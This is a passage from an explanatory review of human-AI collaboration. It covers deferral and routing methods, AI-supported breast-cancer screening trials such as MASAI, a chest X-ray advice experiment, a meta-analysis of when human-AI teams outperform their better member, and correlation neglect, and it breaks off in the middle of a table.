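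Even one person's performance changes over a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% by late morning. A fixed rule might send cases to the radiologists all day, even though a machine with a specificity of 78% would be the better choice by late morning.

Mou and colleagues' system decides whether to defer by tracking whether the person's recent answers were right. It can observe the person only on cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to someone who is doing badly, it may not detect their recovery. In practice, the right answer may also arrive late or never. On photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, the system made better use of changing experts than ordinary learning to defer did, but the experts were simulated. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying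 Experts* (2026) also updates the routing during the work.

*Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* reports that learning to defer works less well when new cases differ from the training data, and recommends switching between deferral rules according to how uncertain the machine is. The relevant uncertainty comes from a lack of similar examples. A machine can estimate it by measuring how far a new case is from typical examples of each possible answer, which may reveal an unfamiliar case even when its ordinary confidence is high.

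A person can also use the machine's uncertainty to set the rule for handing over cases. In one form of uncertainty-aware delegation, software displays how accurate the machine was above each possible confidence threshold on cases held back from training. The person then chooses a threshold and checks which cases the machine would take. This gives people some control over routing without requiring them to judge their own ability, which Fügener and colleagues' participants did badly. However, the display doesn't show whether they would do any better than the machine on the remaining cases.

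*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed 50 works and found that only 10 modelled uncertainty about the person, mostly through rough measures such as questionnaires.

### When human time is short

A routing rule may send people more cases than they can handle. When their time is limited, the machine should hand over the cases where a person would improve the result most, which may not be those where the machine is least confident.

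Suppose the website's moderator has time for 100 posts a day, and 100 posts in a rare dialect now arrive as well. The machine gets 40 of these right, and the moderator would get 45. A machine that defers its least confident answers would send the moderator all the dialect posts and gain 5 right answers. Sending the sarcastic posts instead would gain 12. The designer can raise the penalty for deferring until the number of deferred cases fits the time available.

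A fixed penalty for deferring is too simple if cases arrive unevenly. If a moderator can check 10 posts an hour and the machine sends 12, 10 posts are waiting after five hours, and a new one then has to wait an hour. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore makes the penalty depend on the length of the queue. A doubtful post may be worth sending when the moderator is free but not when many others are waiting. A long queue also slows the machine's learning, because the machine gets the right answer to a deferred case only after the person has dealt with it.

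With several people, the system also has to respect each person's limit. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* describes a 2024 method by Alves and colleagues that does this using estimates of each expert's errors, and can treat some errors as worse than others. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) studies how to learn assignments when every worker has limited capacity. A system that sends every difficult case to its best expert may also tire that expert and make them less accurate. Mou and colleagues mention recent work by Zhang and others that builds the effect of workload on accuracy into the routing rule.

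The same problem arises with AI agents, which may interrupt a person to ask what an instruction means. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource that these questions use up. Most of the methods above decide once who handles a case, whereas an agent may have to decide many times within one task whether to ask.

### Cases chosen because they are hard

People may try harder on cases the machine hands them if they know that it was unsure, or guess differently if they know how the cases were selected. Routing methods usually leave out these reactions and assume that people will be as accurate as they were on similar past cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment that takes such reactions into account.

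In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o's 73.3%.

These averages combine very different cases. When GPT-4o's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while following GPT-4o would have been no better than chance. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow it. They also spent about 40% less time on statements that GPT-4o rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

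The best policy was therefore to let GPT-4o decide when its estimate was outside that range, and to give people the other statements along with its estimates. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that this would raise accuracy to 75.1%, a modest gain over either partner. Most of the predicted gain came from dividing the cases. If people didn't see the estimates, predicted accuracy was still 74.8%, using a slightly different range. In a second experiment, the researchers tested five policies, and each scored within 1.6 points of the prediction.

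Without GPT-4o's estimates, people's expected accuracy was clearly lower on the deferred statements (about 64%) than on all the statements (about 67%). One likely reason is that only 57% of the deferred statements were true, compared with 65% of all the statements, so a tendency to answer "true" would help less. A designer who used the 67% figure would overestimate the benefit of deferral.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026. The best policy would give people far fewer statements than before, though still a substantial share, and the team would be only negligibly more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. This estimate counts only accuracy. With even a small penalty for asking people, the comparison rule would probably leave nearly all the statements to the machine.

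## Does dividing cases between doctors and machines work in the clinic?

Most of the evidence for routing so far comes from simulated experts or from answers that researchers recombined afterwards. Breast-cancer screening is a tougher test because it involves real patients and radiologists, and because programmes have long had a fixed way of dividing the work.

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), a practice called double reading. Doubtful cases can go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Recalling a woman who turns out not to have cancer is a false positive.

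Double reading takes a lot of work for a small gain, because only about 5 in 1,000 screened women have a cancer that the radiologists find. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists. Two readers still miss some cancers, which doctors diagnose before the next screening. About 20–30% of these interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

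A machine could take over some of the reading in several ways. The table gives rough workloads for 1,000 women, leaving out consensus meetings:

| Arrangement | Readings by radiologists | Mammograms no radiologist reads |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary double reading | 2,000 | 0 |
| Machine replaces one of the two readers | 1,000 | 0 |
| Machine clears the 600 it is surest are normal, two radiologists read the rest | 800 | 600 |
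| One radiologist reads everything, a second reads the 70 with the highest risk scores | 1,070 | 0 |

Only the arrangement with 800 readings is deferral in the sense of the previous section, where the machine decides some cases alone.

### Splitting the cases on paper

Christian Leibig and colleagues tested deferral in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), using past mammograms from German screening sites. Their program classified cases as normal or suspicious when its confidence was high and left the rest to a radiologist.

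On mammograms from outside its training sites, the program alone caught 84.6% of cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of healthy women. The average radiologist did better on both measures. But the combination, in which the program decided 63% of the cases, caught 2.6 percentage points more cancers than the average radiologist and correctly cleared 1.0 percentage point more healthy women. The program improved the result despite being weaker overall because it was very accurate where it was confident. The study compared the combination with a single radiologist, not with double reading.

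Leibig and colleagues' program relied on its own confidence to decide what to pass on. CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, also takes account of how well doctors do. It works alongside an existing diagnostic program and learns from past cases. For each one, it needs the program's score, the doctors' decision and the patient's true condition. It doesn't need the image. From these records, CoDoC estimates who is more likely to be right at each level of the score. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers:

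| Program's score | Past cases | Program right | Doctors right | Rule for new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,000 | 990 | 970 | Use the program |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 200 | 130 | 165 | Defer to the doctors |
| Above 0.6 | 50 | 42 | 40 | Use the program |
| Total right | 1,250 | 1,162 | 1,175 | 1,197 |

A hospital can also count a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm, which changes the range of scores that go to the doctors.

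CoDoC needs only the scores, so it can work with programs from different manufacturers. But it treats all cases with the same score alike. If doctors are good at one kind of case and bad at another, and the program gives both a score of 0.4, CoDoC cannot separate them.

On records from a British screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, in which another expert settles disagreements. It missed no more cancers and cut the doctors' workload by 66%.

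Both studies are retrospective, so no radiologist worked under either system. The radiologists made their decisions while reading ordinary lists of mostly healthy women, and they might do better or worse on a list of doubtful cases. The records are also incomplete. Doctors mainly biopsy women whom radiologists recall, so if the machine flags a woman with a slow-growing cancer whom the radiologists cleared, the cancer may never appear in the data, and the flag then counts as a false alarm.

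### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested a division of work between doctors and AI on real patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to either AI-supported reading or standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and reports the cancers found at screening.

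In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up about 7% of the total. The program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they read the image without the marks before switching them on. They made every final decision themselves. They rolled a die before each session to choose which group's mammograms to read, so they knew which group they were reading.

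*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) added results for interval cancers after two years of follow-up, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of cases. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of healthy women it correctly cleared.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
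|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. Finding more cancers isn't always better, because some would never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. None of the increase was in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, which is the most likely to be harmless. The extra invasive cancers were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes.

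The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20% with AI-supported reading, and they did. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This is good evidence that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this outcome, but only weak evidence that it is better.

The higher sensitivity (*p* = 0.03) comes mostly from the extra detections. Screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at a later screening or not at all. The benefit of earlier detection depends on how many of those cancers would have become dangerous.

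### How much of this was due to allocation?

MASAI used the risk score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram and, at the same time, used the scores and marks as advice to the radiologists. Lång and colleagues intended the advice to make them look harder at mammograms with high scores and be less inclined to recall women with low scores, which was expected to reduce false positives.

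The extra cancers were probably found because of the program's advice, since removing a reader is unlikely to reveal a cancer that two readers would miss. The reduction in work came almost entirely from the allocation. Measuring the two effects separately would have required another group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the program's help.

An interim analysis by Lång and colleagues, covering the first 80,000 women, gives some idea of how well the program directed the second reader. These are the results for women in the AI group who received a score:

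| Risk score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The second reader saw only 7% of the mammograms, but those contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. If a second reader normally finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, dropping all second readings would miss about 23 cancers in a group the size of MASAI's. If 85% of those 23 had a score of 10, allocation by risk score would miss three or four. That estimate is probably optimistic, because cancers that one radiologist misses may also be harder for the program to detect. Still, even several times that many missed cancers would be few compared with the 76 extra cancers.

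The same data suggest that letting the program alone clear low-risk mammograms, those scored 1 to 7, would have removed about two thirds of the remaining readings and missed up to 6 of the 244 cancers found. At Lång and colleagues' assumed speed of 50 mammograms an hour, a radiologist would need about 100 hours to find one of those six, time that some programmes might prefer to use elsewhere.

However, radiologists had information that the program lacked. About a quarter of recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were due to symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A screening service that let the program clear these mammograms would still need to send women with symptoms to a doctor.

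Radiologists were also valuable for the cases the program rated highest risk. It flagged about 1% of mammograms as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. In the interim analysis, they recalled 189 of 490, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. Automatic recall would have brought back another 301 women, which could have increased the 617 false positives in the whole AI group by almost half.

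A better machine would improve how cases are divided, but perhaps not for every kind of cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the share stayed at about 45%, so more than half of them would still get only one reader under MASAI's rule.

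A study led by Karin Dembrower at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm separates allocation from advice more clearly. The machine read the mammograms of 55,581 women alongside two radiologists, who could not see its results while reading. Any suspicious case went to a consensus meeting. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could compare combinations of readers. One radiologist and the machine did about as well as two radiologists, with fewer false positives, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. So did the machine alone, although radiologists still made the final decision at the meeting. A machine can therefore replace a reader without anyone following its advice, but Hernström and colleagues put the increase in cancers found at only 4–5% in this study and a similar Hungarian one, compared with 29% in MASAI. The studies used different software, so advice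 may explain only part of the gap.

### From trials to routine use

Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI-supported screening. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* found a cancer detection rate of 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without. Two radiologists still read each mammogram, so this is mainly evidence about AI advising radiologists rather than dividing cases with them. The radiologists also chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed.

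*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, cites another non-randomised study in which detection rose by 17% while reading work fell by 34% and false positives by 32%. Detection and workload improved less than in MASAI, but MASAI did not reduce false positives. Without random assignment, other changes in a screening programme could account for some of the difference.

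More trials would be useful because all of MASAI's readings took place at one Swedish centre, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. In November 2026, England launched a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

Clinics can also use risk scores to allocate scarce equipment. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports results from ScreenTrustMRI, a trial for women whose mammograms looked normal but whom a program rated as high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an extra MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. This is good evidence that the scans help such women, but to learn how much the program's selection contributed, researchers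 would have to compare it with another way of choosing whom to scan.

### Advice that did not help

AI advice seems to have worked well in MASAI, but it did not improve average performance in a large experiment with chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess cases from a set of 324 past patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, predictions from the program CheXpert, or both. They estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

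Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared these estimates with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The main analysis covered two broad abnormalities, one in the lungs and one around the heart.

The radiologists could have improved by using CheXpert, which was more accurate than 78% of them. An ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Seeing CheXpert's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to CheXpert's, but their average error did not fall. Clinical histories, which CheXpert never saw, reduced the error by 4%.

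The average combines two opposite effects. CheXpert's predictions helped when they gave an abnormality a very low probability, and did harm when they were uncertain. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give an uncertain prediction little weight and should not do worse for having seen it.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to two mistakes. Radiologists gave CheXpert's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although both partners had looked at the same X-ray. The researchers' best-fitting model can be written in odds, where a probability of *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*):

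*new odds* = (*own odds*)^0.88 × (*AI odds* / *base odds*)^0.26.

The base odds come from how common the abnormality is. An exponent of 1 would give evidence its full weight, so 0.26 means radiologists heavily discounted the prediction.

Suppose that 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates the probability of an abnormality at 40%, while the program's estimate is 30%. Converted to odds, the radiologist's estimate is 0.67, the program's is 0.43 and the base rate is 0.11. The formula gives odds of 0.70 × 1.42, or about 1, so the radiologist's estimate rises from 40% to 50%.

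The program's 30% may not be new evidence for the abnormality, even though it is well above 10%, because it may be based on the same shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. If past patients with this pair of estimates had the abnormality 35% of the time, the radiologist should have lowered the estimate. Counting the same evidence twice can move the estimate in the wrong direction, whereas giving a prediction too little weight would only make the improvement smaller.

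The researchers sorted the radiologists' assessments by the effect this double counting should have. The error is the gap between a radiologist's estimate and the specialists' verdict, which is coded as 1 for present and 0 for absent. The average error is 0.22 overall.

| Expected effect of treating the prediction as independent | Share of assessments | Change in error after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
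| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, perhaps too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes almost exactly cancel out.

### One partner or the other

Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case: CheXpert, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see CheXpert's prediction. When CheXpert gave an abnormality a very low probability, it did better alone than radiologists who saw its prediction. When it gave an intermediate probability, radiologists did better without seeing the prediction. Showing radiologists the prediction was therefore rarely the best choice. They also took about 4% longer when they saw it.

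The best division also depends on the cost of mistakes. The researchers valued a radiologist's time at $10 per case. For lung abnormalities, if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, CheXpert should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should decide about half the cases, mostly without seeing CheXpert's prediction. Compared with sending every case to a radiologist, the most accurate division would reduce errors and save about $4.90 per case.

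These savings may be hard to achieve in a hospital. The calculation considers one abnormality at a time, but a radiologist usually checks an X-ray for many. If someone still has to look for the others after the machine rules one out, the hospital saves little time. The policy was also calculated from the experiment's data, and nobody has worked under it.

There is also less support for hiding predictions than for dividing the work. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the best policy let people see the machine's estimates, though these helped very little. Participants gave the estimates too little weight mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

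The chest X-ray results are less at odds with MASAI than they seem. Agarwal and colleagues found that predictions helped when the program was confident that nothing was wrong, and about three quarters of the women in MASAI's AI group had low scores, from 1 to 7. MASAI's program also marked suspicious areas, so a radiologist could check whether each one was a tumour, which isn't possible with only a probability. These differences are a plausible explanation, but no trial has tested them directly.

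Radiologists may also use advice differently after years of using it. The participants in the chest X-ray experiment saw only 50 examples of CheXpert's output before they began. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a program that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patient mortality didn't change. The radiologists may have learned when the program was right, or simply become more willing to agree with it.

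## How often does a team outperform its better member?

AI advice seems to have helped in the MASAI trial but not, on average, in the chest X-ray experiment. To see which result is more typical, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone searched for experiments that measured people alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same task (*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, 2024). Of the 5,126 papers in their initial search, 74 qualified. These describe 106 experiments and provide 370 comparisons, because many experiments tested several versions of a team or scored it in several ways.

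The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*, which measures a difference in standard deviations:

*g* = (*team's average* − *comparison average*) / *standard deviation*,

with a small correction for small samples. The standard deviation describes how widely individual scores spread around their average. By convention, a *g* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

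On average, teams did worse than their better member, with a *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than the person alone, with a *g* of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, if teams averaged 75, their better members would average 77.3 and people alone would average 68.6. The typical team therefore achieved augmentation but not synergy. The augmentation figure may be too high, because the researchers found signs that journals favour studies in which the team beats the person. They found no such signs for synergy.

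Results vary widely between teams around the average. On decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat its better member in 140 of 315 comparisons, or 44%. That count includes tiny leads that may be due to chance. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because the partner with the higher measured average may have scored higher partly by luck.

### When the person is the stronger partner

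Much of the variation depends on which partner is better alone:

| Better alone | Comparisons | Team against person alone | Team against better partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| Person | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The two figures in the bottom row differ only because they come from separate statistical models of the same comparison. A strong machine raised people's scores more than a weak one did, but the team usually still scored lower than the machine alone.

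Cabrera and colleagues tested both situations with the same design, the same pool of participants and machines of equal accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues report these results:

| | Machine alone | Person alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. Malone gives the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

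Some arithmetic fits this idea. Suppose that a person who disagrees with the machine accepts its answer in a random share *q* of the disagreements. On average, the team then scores

*person's score* + *q* × (*machine's score* − *person's score*).

If participants accept the machine's answer at random in a fraction *q* of disagreements, their expected accuracy on the hotel reviews is 55 + 18*q* percent. This comes to 69% when *q* is 0.78, so participants could have done equally well by choosing at random in this way. For the birds, the expected accuracy is 81 − 8*q* percent, which cannot exceed 81%. To reach 90%, participants must have chosen well between the two answers or found right answers that neither partner had given alone.

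The people judging reviews also had less to contribute. They were right 55% of the time, which is barely better than guessing, since a review is either fake or genuine. Many of the cases that only the person got right were probably lucky guesses, and no rule can pick those out in advance. Accepting every answer from the machine would have scored 73%, which may have been hard to beat.

Another likely reason for the pattern is that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Someone who is better than the machine can match the level the team has to beat by ignoring the advice, while someone who is worse has to accept a lot of advice just to reach that level. When the machine is stronger, letting it allocate the work may help, as in the photograph experiment by Fügener and colleagues.

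### Deciding, creating and dividing the work

Teams also did better at creating things than at making decisions. Decision tasks, in which people choose between options or estimate a number, made up 336 of the comparisons and had an average *g* of −0.27. The other 34 involved creating something, such as a text or a picture, and averaged 0.19. The 0.19 average could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48), but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't (*p* = 0.006).

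Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks have an advantage because they contain different kinds of work. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine details to the machine. But in most of the decision tasks, both partners did the whole job and the person then chose an answer.

Teams roughly matched their better member on tasks that used images (*g* = 0.07) but did far worse than that member on tasks that used only numbers (*g* = −1.08, from 24 comparisons). A person looking at the same table of figures as a statistical model may have little to add. Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not significantly affect synergy.

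Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the work to each partner in advance:

| Division of work | Person alone | Machine alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical therapist gives feedback on the features of a case, machine then assesses the patient | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Machine classifies some images and passes the rest to a person | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Machine summarises a post, person edits the summary | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 |

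The first two teams achieved synergy. The third did not, perhaps because the machine wrote the first draft even though people wrote better summaries. The three experiments provide four comparisons, with an average *g* of 0.22 (confidence interval −0.42 to 0.87), so dividing work in advance could help greatly or do real harm. The meta-analysis mainly covers people who receive advice, so its negative average should not count against dividing work this way, which researchers had hardly tested.

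### What the experiments leave out

All the experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and ChatGPT didn't come out until November 2022. Most of the machines were image classifiers or simpler statistical models, and in 65 comparisons the researchers had scripted the machine's output. Participants usually saw a single recommended answer and couldn't ask about it. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how people work with a language model that can discuss its answer. Machines have also become much more capable since then, so the machine is now more often the stronger partner. The older teams fell furthest short of their better member when that was the case.

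The average *g* for synergy rose from −0.56 in 2020 to −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this rise cautiously, because researchers may simply have begun to design experiments that gave teams a better chance.

The selection rule excluded other useful evidence. An experiment had to report how well the machine did alone, so a trial without a machine-only group, such as MASAI, would not qualify. Tasks that neither partner can do alone would not qualify either. Average performance also doesn't capture all of a team's value. A bank might reasonably keep a person who slightly lowers overall accuracy but catches the rare mistakes that would cost it millions.

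Health care shows a similar pattern. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, which found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the machine's output alongside their own assessment than when one partner handed the case to the other.

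### Did people have a chance to learn?

In the Marvin game, players gradually learned where the machine was weak because they saw the right answer after every decision. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave people such outcome feedback. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. All 370 comparisons came from laboratory or online settings, according to their supplement.

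The researchers then compared synergy in studies with and without feedback. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right:

| | Without feedback | With feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Studies in which the machine's answers came with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

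The model estimates each difference directly, so a difference may not equal the gap between the other two figures. Across all studies, the evidence that feedback matters is weak. It is stronger in studies where participants also saw explanations, where the data raised the odds that feedback matters by a factor of 21. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

It makes sense that people would need feedback to benefit from explanations, because a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people can learn which explanations to believe only if they find out which answers were right. The same may be true of confidence scores, which helped in the income-prediction experiment with feedback but not in the one without it.

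Still, this finding is a reason to run better experiments. It doesn't prove that feedback produces synergy, because none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, and those that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adjusting for one other feature of the studies, and the estimated effect of feedback stayed in the same direction. But only 24 comparisons combined feedback with explanations, and the interval for those teams includes zero. Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) reports that such teams "tended to outperform the better partner", which matches the central estimate but omits its uncertainty.

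These figures could also underestimate the benefit, because most studies reported only an average over all cases, including the early ones that people answered before they had learned anything. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, people learned to follow a more accurate machine, provided they had some informative signal to go on.

Useful feedback may be hard to get outside the laboratory. Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers, points out that asking a chatbot whether its last answer was right doesn't count, because the reply may be wrong too.

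### Combining answers with a formula

Another approach is to have both partners answer separately and combine their answers with a formula, instead of asking people to weigh the machine's advice. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tried this with 4,800 images they had made harder to recognise by adding visual noise. People named the object in each image and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, while image classifiers gave a probability for every possible label. From images with known answers, a statistical model learned how reliable each partner's confidence was and how closely the two were correlated. It then produced a joint answer for new images.

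In a harder test than synergy, the researchers checked whether a person paired with a classifier outperformed both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers, with the model combining each pair's answers in the same way. Many mixed pairs did, especially when the images were very noisy. A person paired with AlexNet, an older and less accurate classifier, did not always outperform two people.

Mixed pairs have an advantage because their errors are less alike. Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's underlying confidence and a classifier's, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers. Their model treats each partner's evidence as a signal mixed with noise. If two partners are equally good and their correlation is *ρ*, combining them strengthens the signal by a factor of

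√(2 / (1 + *ρ*)).

At a correlation of 1 the factor is 1, so the second partner adds nothing. Here is what the model implies for yes-or-no questions:

| First partner right | Second partner right | Correlation | Combined answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.7 | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 0.4 | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 88% |
| 90% | 80% | 0.4 | 91% |
| 90% | 70% | 0.4 | 90% |

The benefit shrinks quickly when one partner is much better, as the last two rows show. Even with ideal weights, a person who is right 70% of the time adds essentially nothing to a machine that is right 90% of the time, unless the two partners' evidence is less correlated than assumed here.

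So in many experiments, the team may have had little to gain. Hemmer and colleagues distinguish a team's potential for complementarity from the part that it realises. In their example of 25 cases, the machine's 13 errors are the potential, and the team realises a net gain of 4. A team that does worse than its better member has a negative net gain, but that result doesn't show how much potential there was. The statistical comparison that Steyvers and Kumar recommend can help estimate it.

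Berger and colleagues consider synergy well documented when researchers combine independent judgements statistically, but not when people interact with the machine's output. This difference makes sense because a formula can take its weights from hundreds of cases with known answers and apply them to every case, whereas a person has to guess how accurate the machine is and usually gives it too little weight. When judgements are combined statistically, the person also answers before seeing the machine's answer, so it can't influence theirs.

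None of this guarantees a gain, and the confidence-based routing rules that Shi and colleagues tested didn't produce one on average. A formula for combining judgments saves no labour, because both partners have to do all the work. It also needs past cases that resemble the new ones and a usable measure of the machine's confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models by deriving confidence from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is according to the model.

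### When the machine repeats what the person already knows

The double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists can reverse a decision. Suppose a doctor has one clue for an illness, with a strength of 2, and others against it, with a total strength of 3. The balance is −1, so the doctor decides the patient is healthy. A machine that detected only the first clue reports +2. If the doctor adds this to the −1, the total becomes +1 and the diagnosis changes, although the doctor has learned nothing new.

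Psychologists call this mistake correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out when it makes a team worse. In their model, a person who ignores the overlap decides according to whether

*own evidence* + *trust* × *machine's evidence*

is positive or negative. The effect depends on how accurate the machine is and on the overlap, which is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. For a person who is right 75% of the time and gives the machine's evidence full weight, the model implies the following:

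| Overlap | Person alone is best if the machine's accuracy is | Team is best if it is | Machine alone is best if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | – | Below 85% | Above 85% |
| 50% | – | Below 80% | Above 80% |
| 90% | Below 73% | 73% to 76% | Above 76% |

Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse than either partner alone. For someone who doesn't, high overlap leaves only a narrow range of machine accuracy in which the team beats both partners. Giving the machine's evidence less weight can help. At 90% overlap, if the person gives it half weight, only machines with an accuracy below 70% do harm, but the machine alone overtakes the team at a slightly lower accuracy than before. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also studies how overlap reduces what the machine can add and leads people to count evidence twice.

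*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, MIT's November 2026 announcement of the study on WebWire, states that a team with high overlap and strong correlation neglect will do worse than either partner would alone. This overstates the result, because in the model the team can do worse than the person but never worse than the weaker partner. The announcement also gives the example of a radiologist who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis because the machine agrees. The agreement could well stop the radiologist from seeking another opinion, but it doesn't change the diagnosis. The lost accuracy in the model comes from cases like the doctor's, where the partners disagree and the person wrongly switches.

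Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 answers to multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The 315 participants first answered alone and rated their confidence, then saw an answer from one of two language models and could change their own.

| | Machine alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
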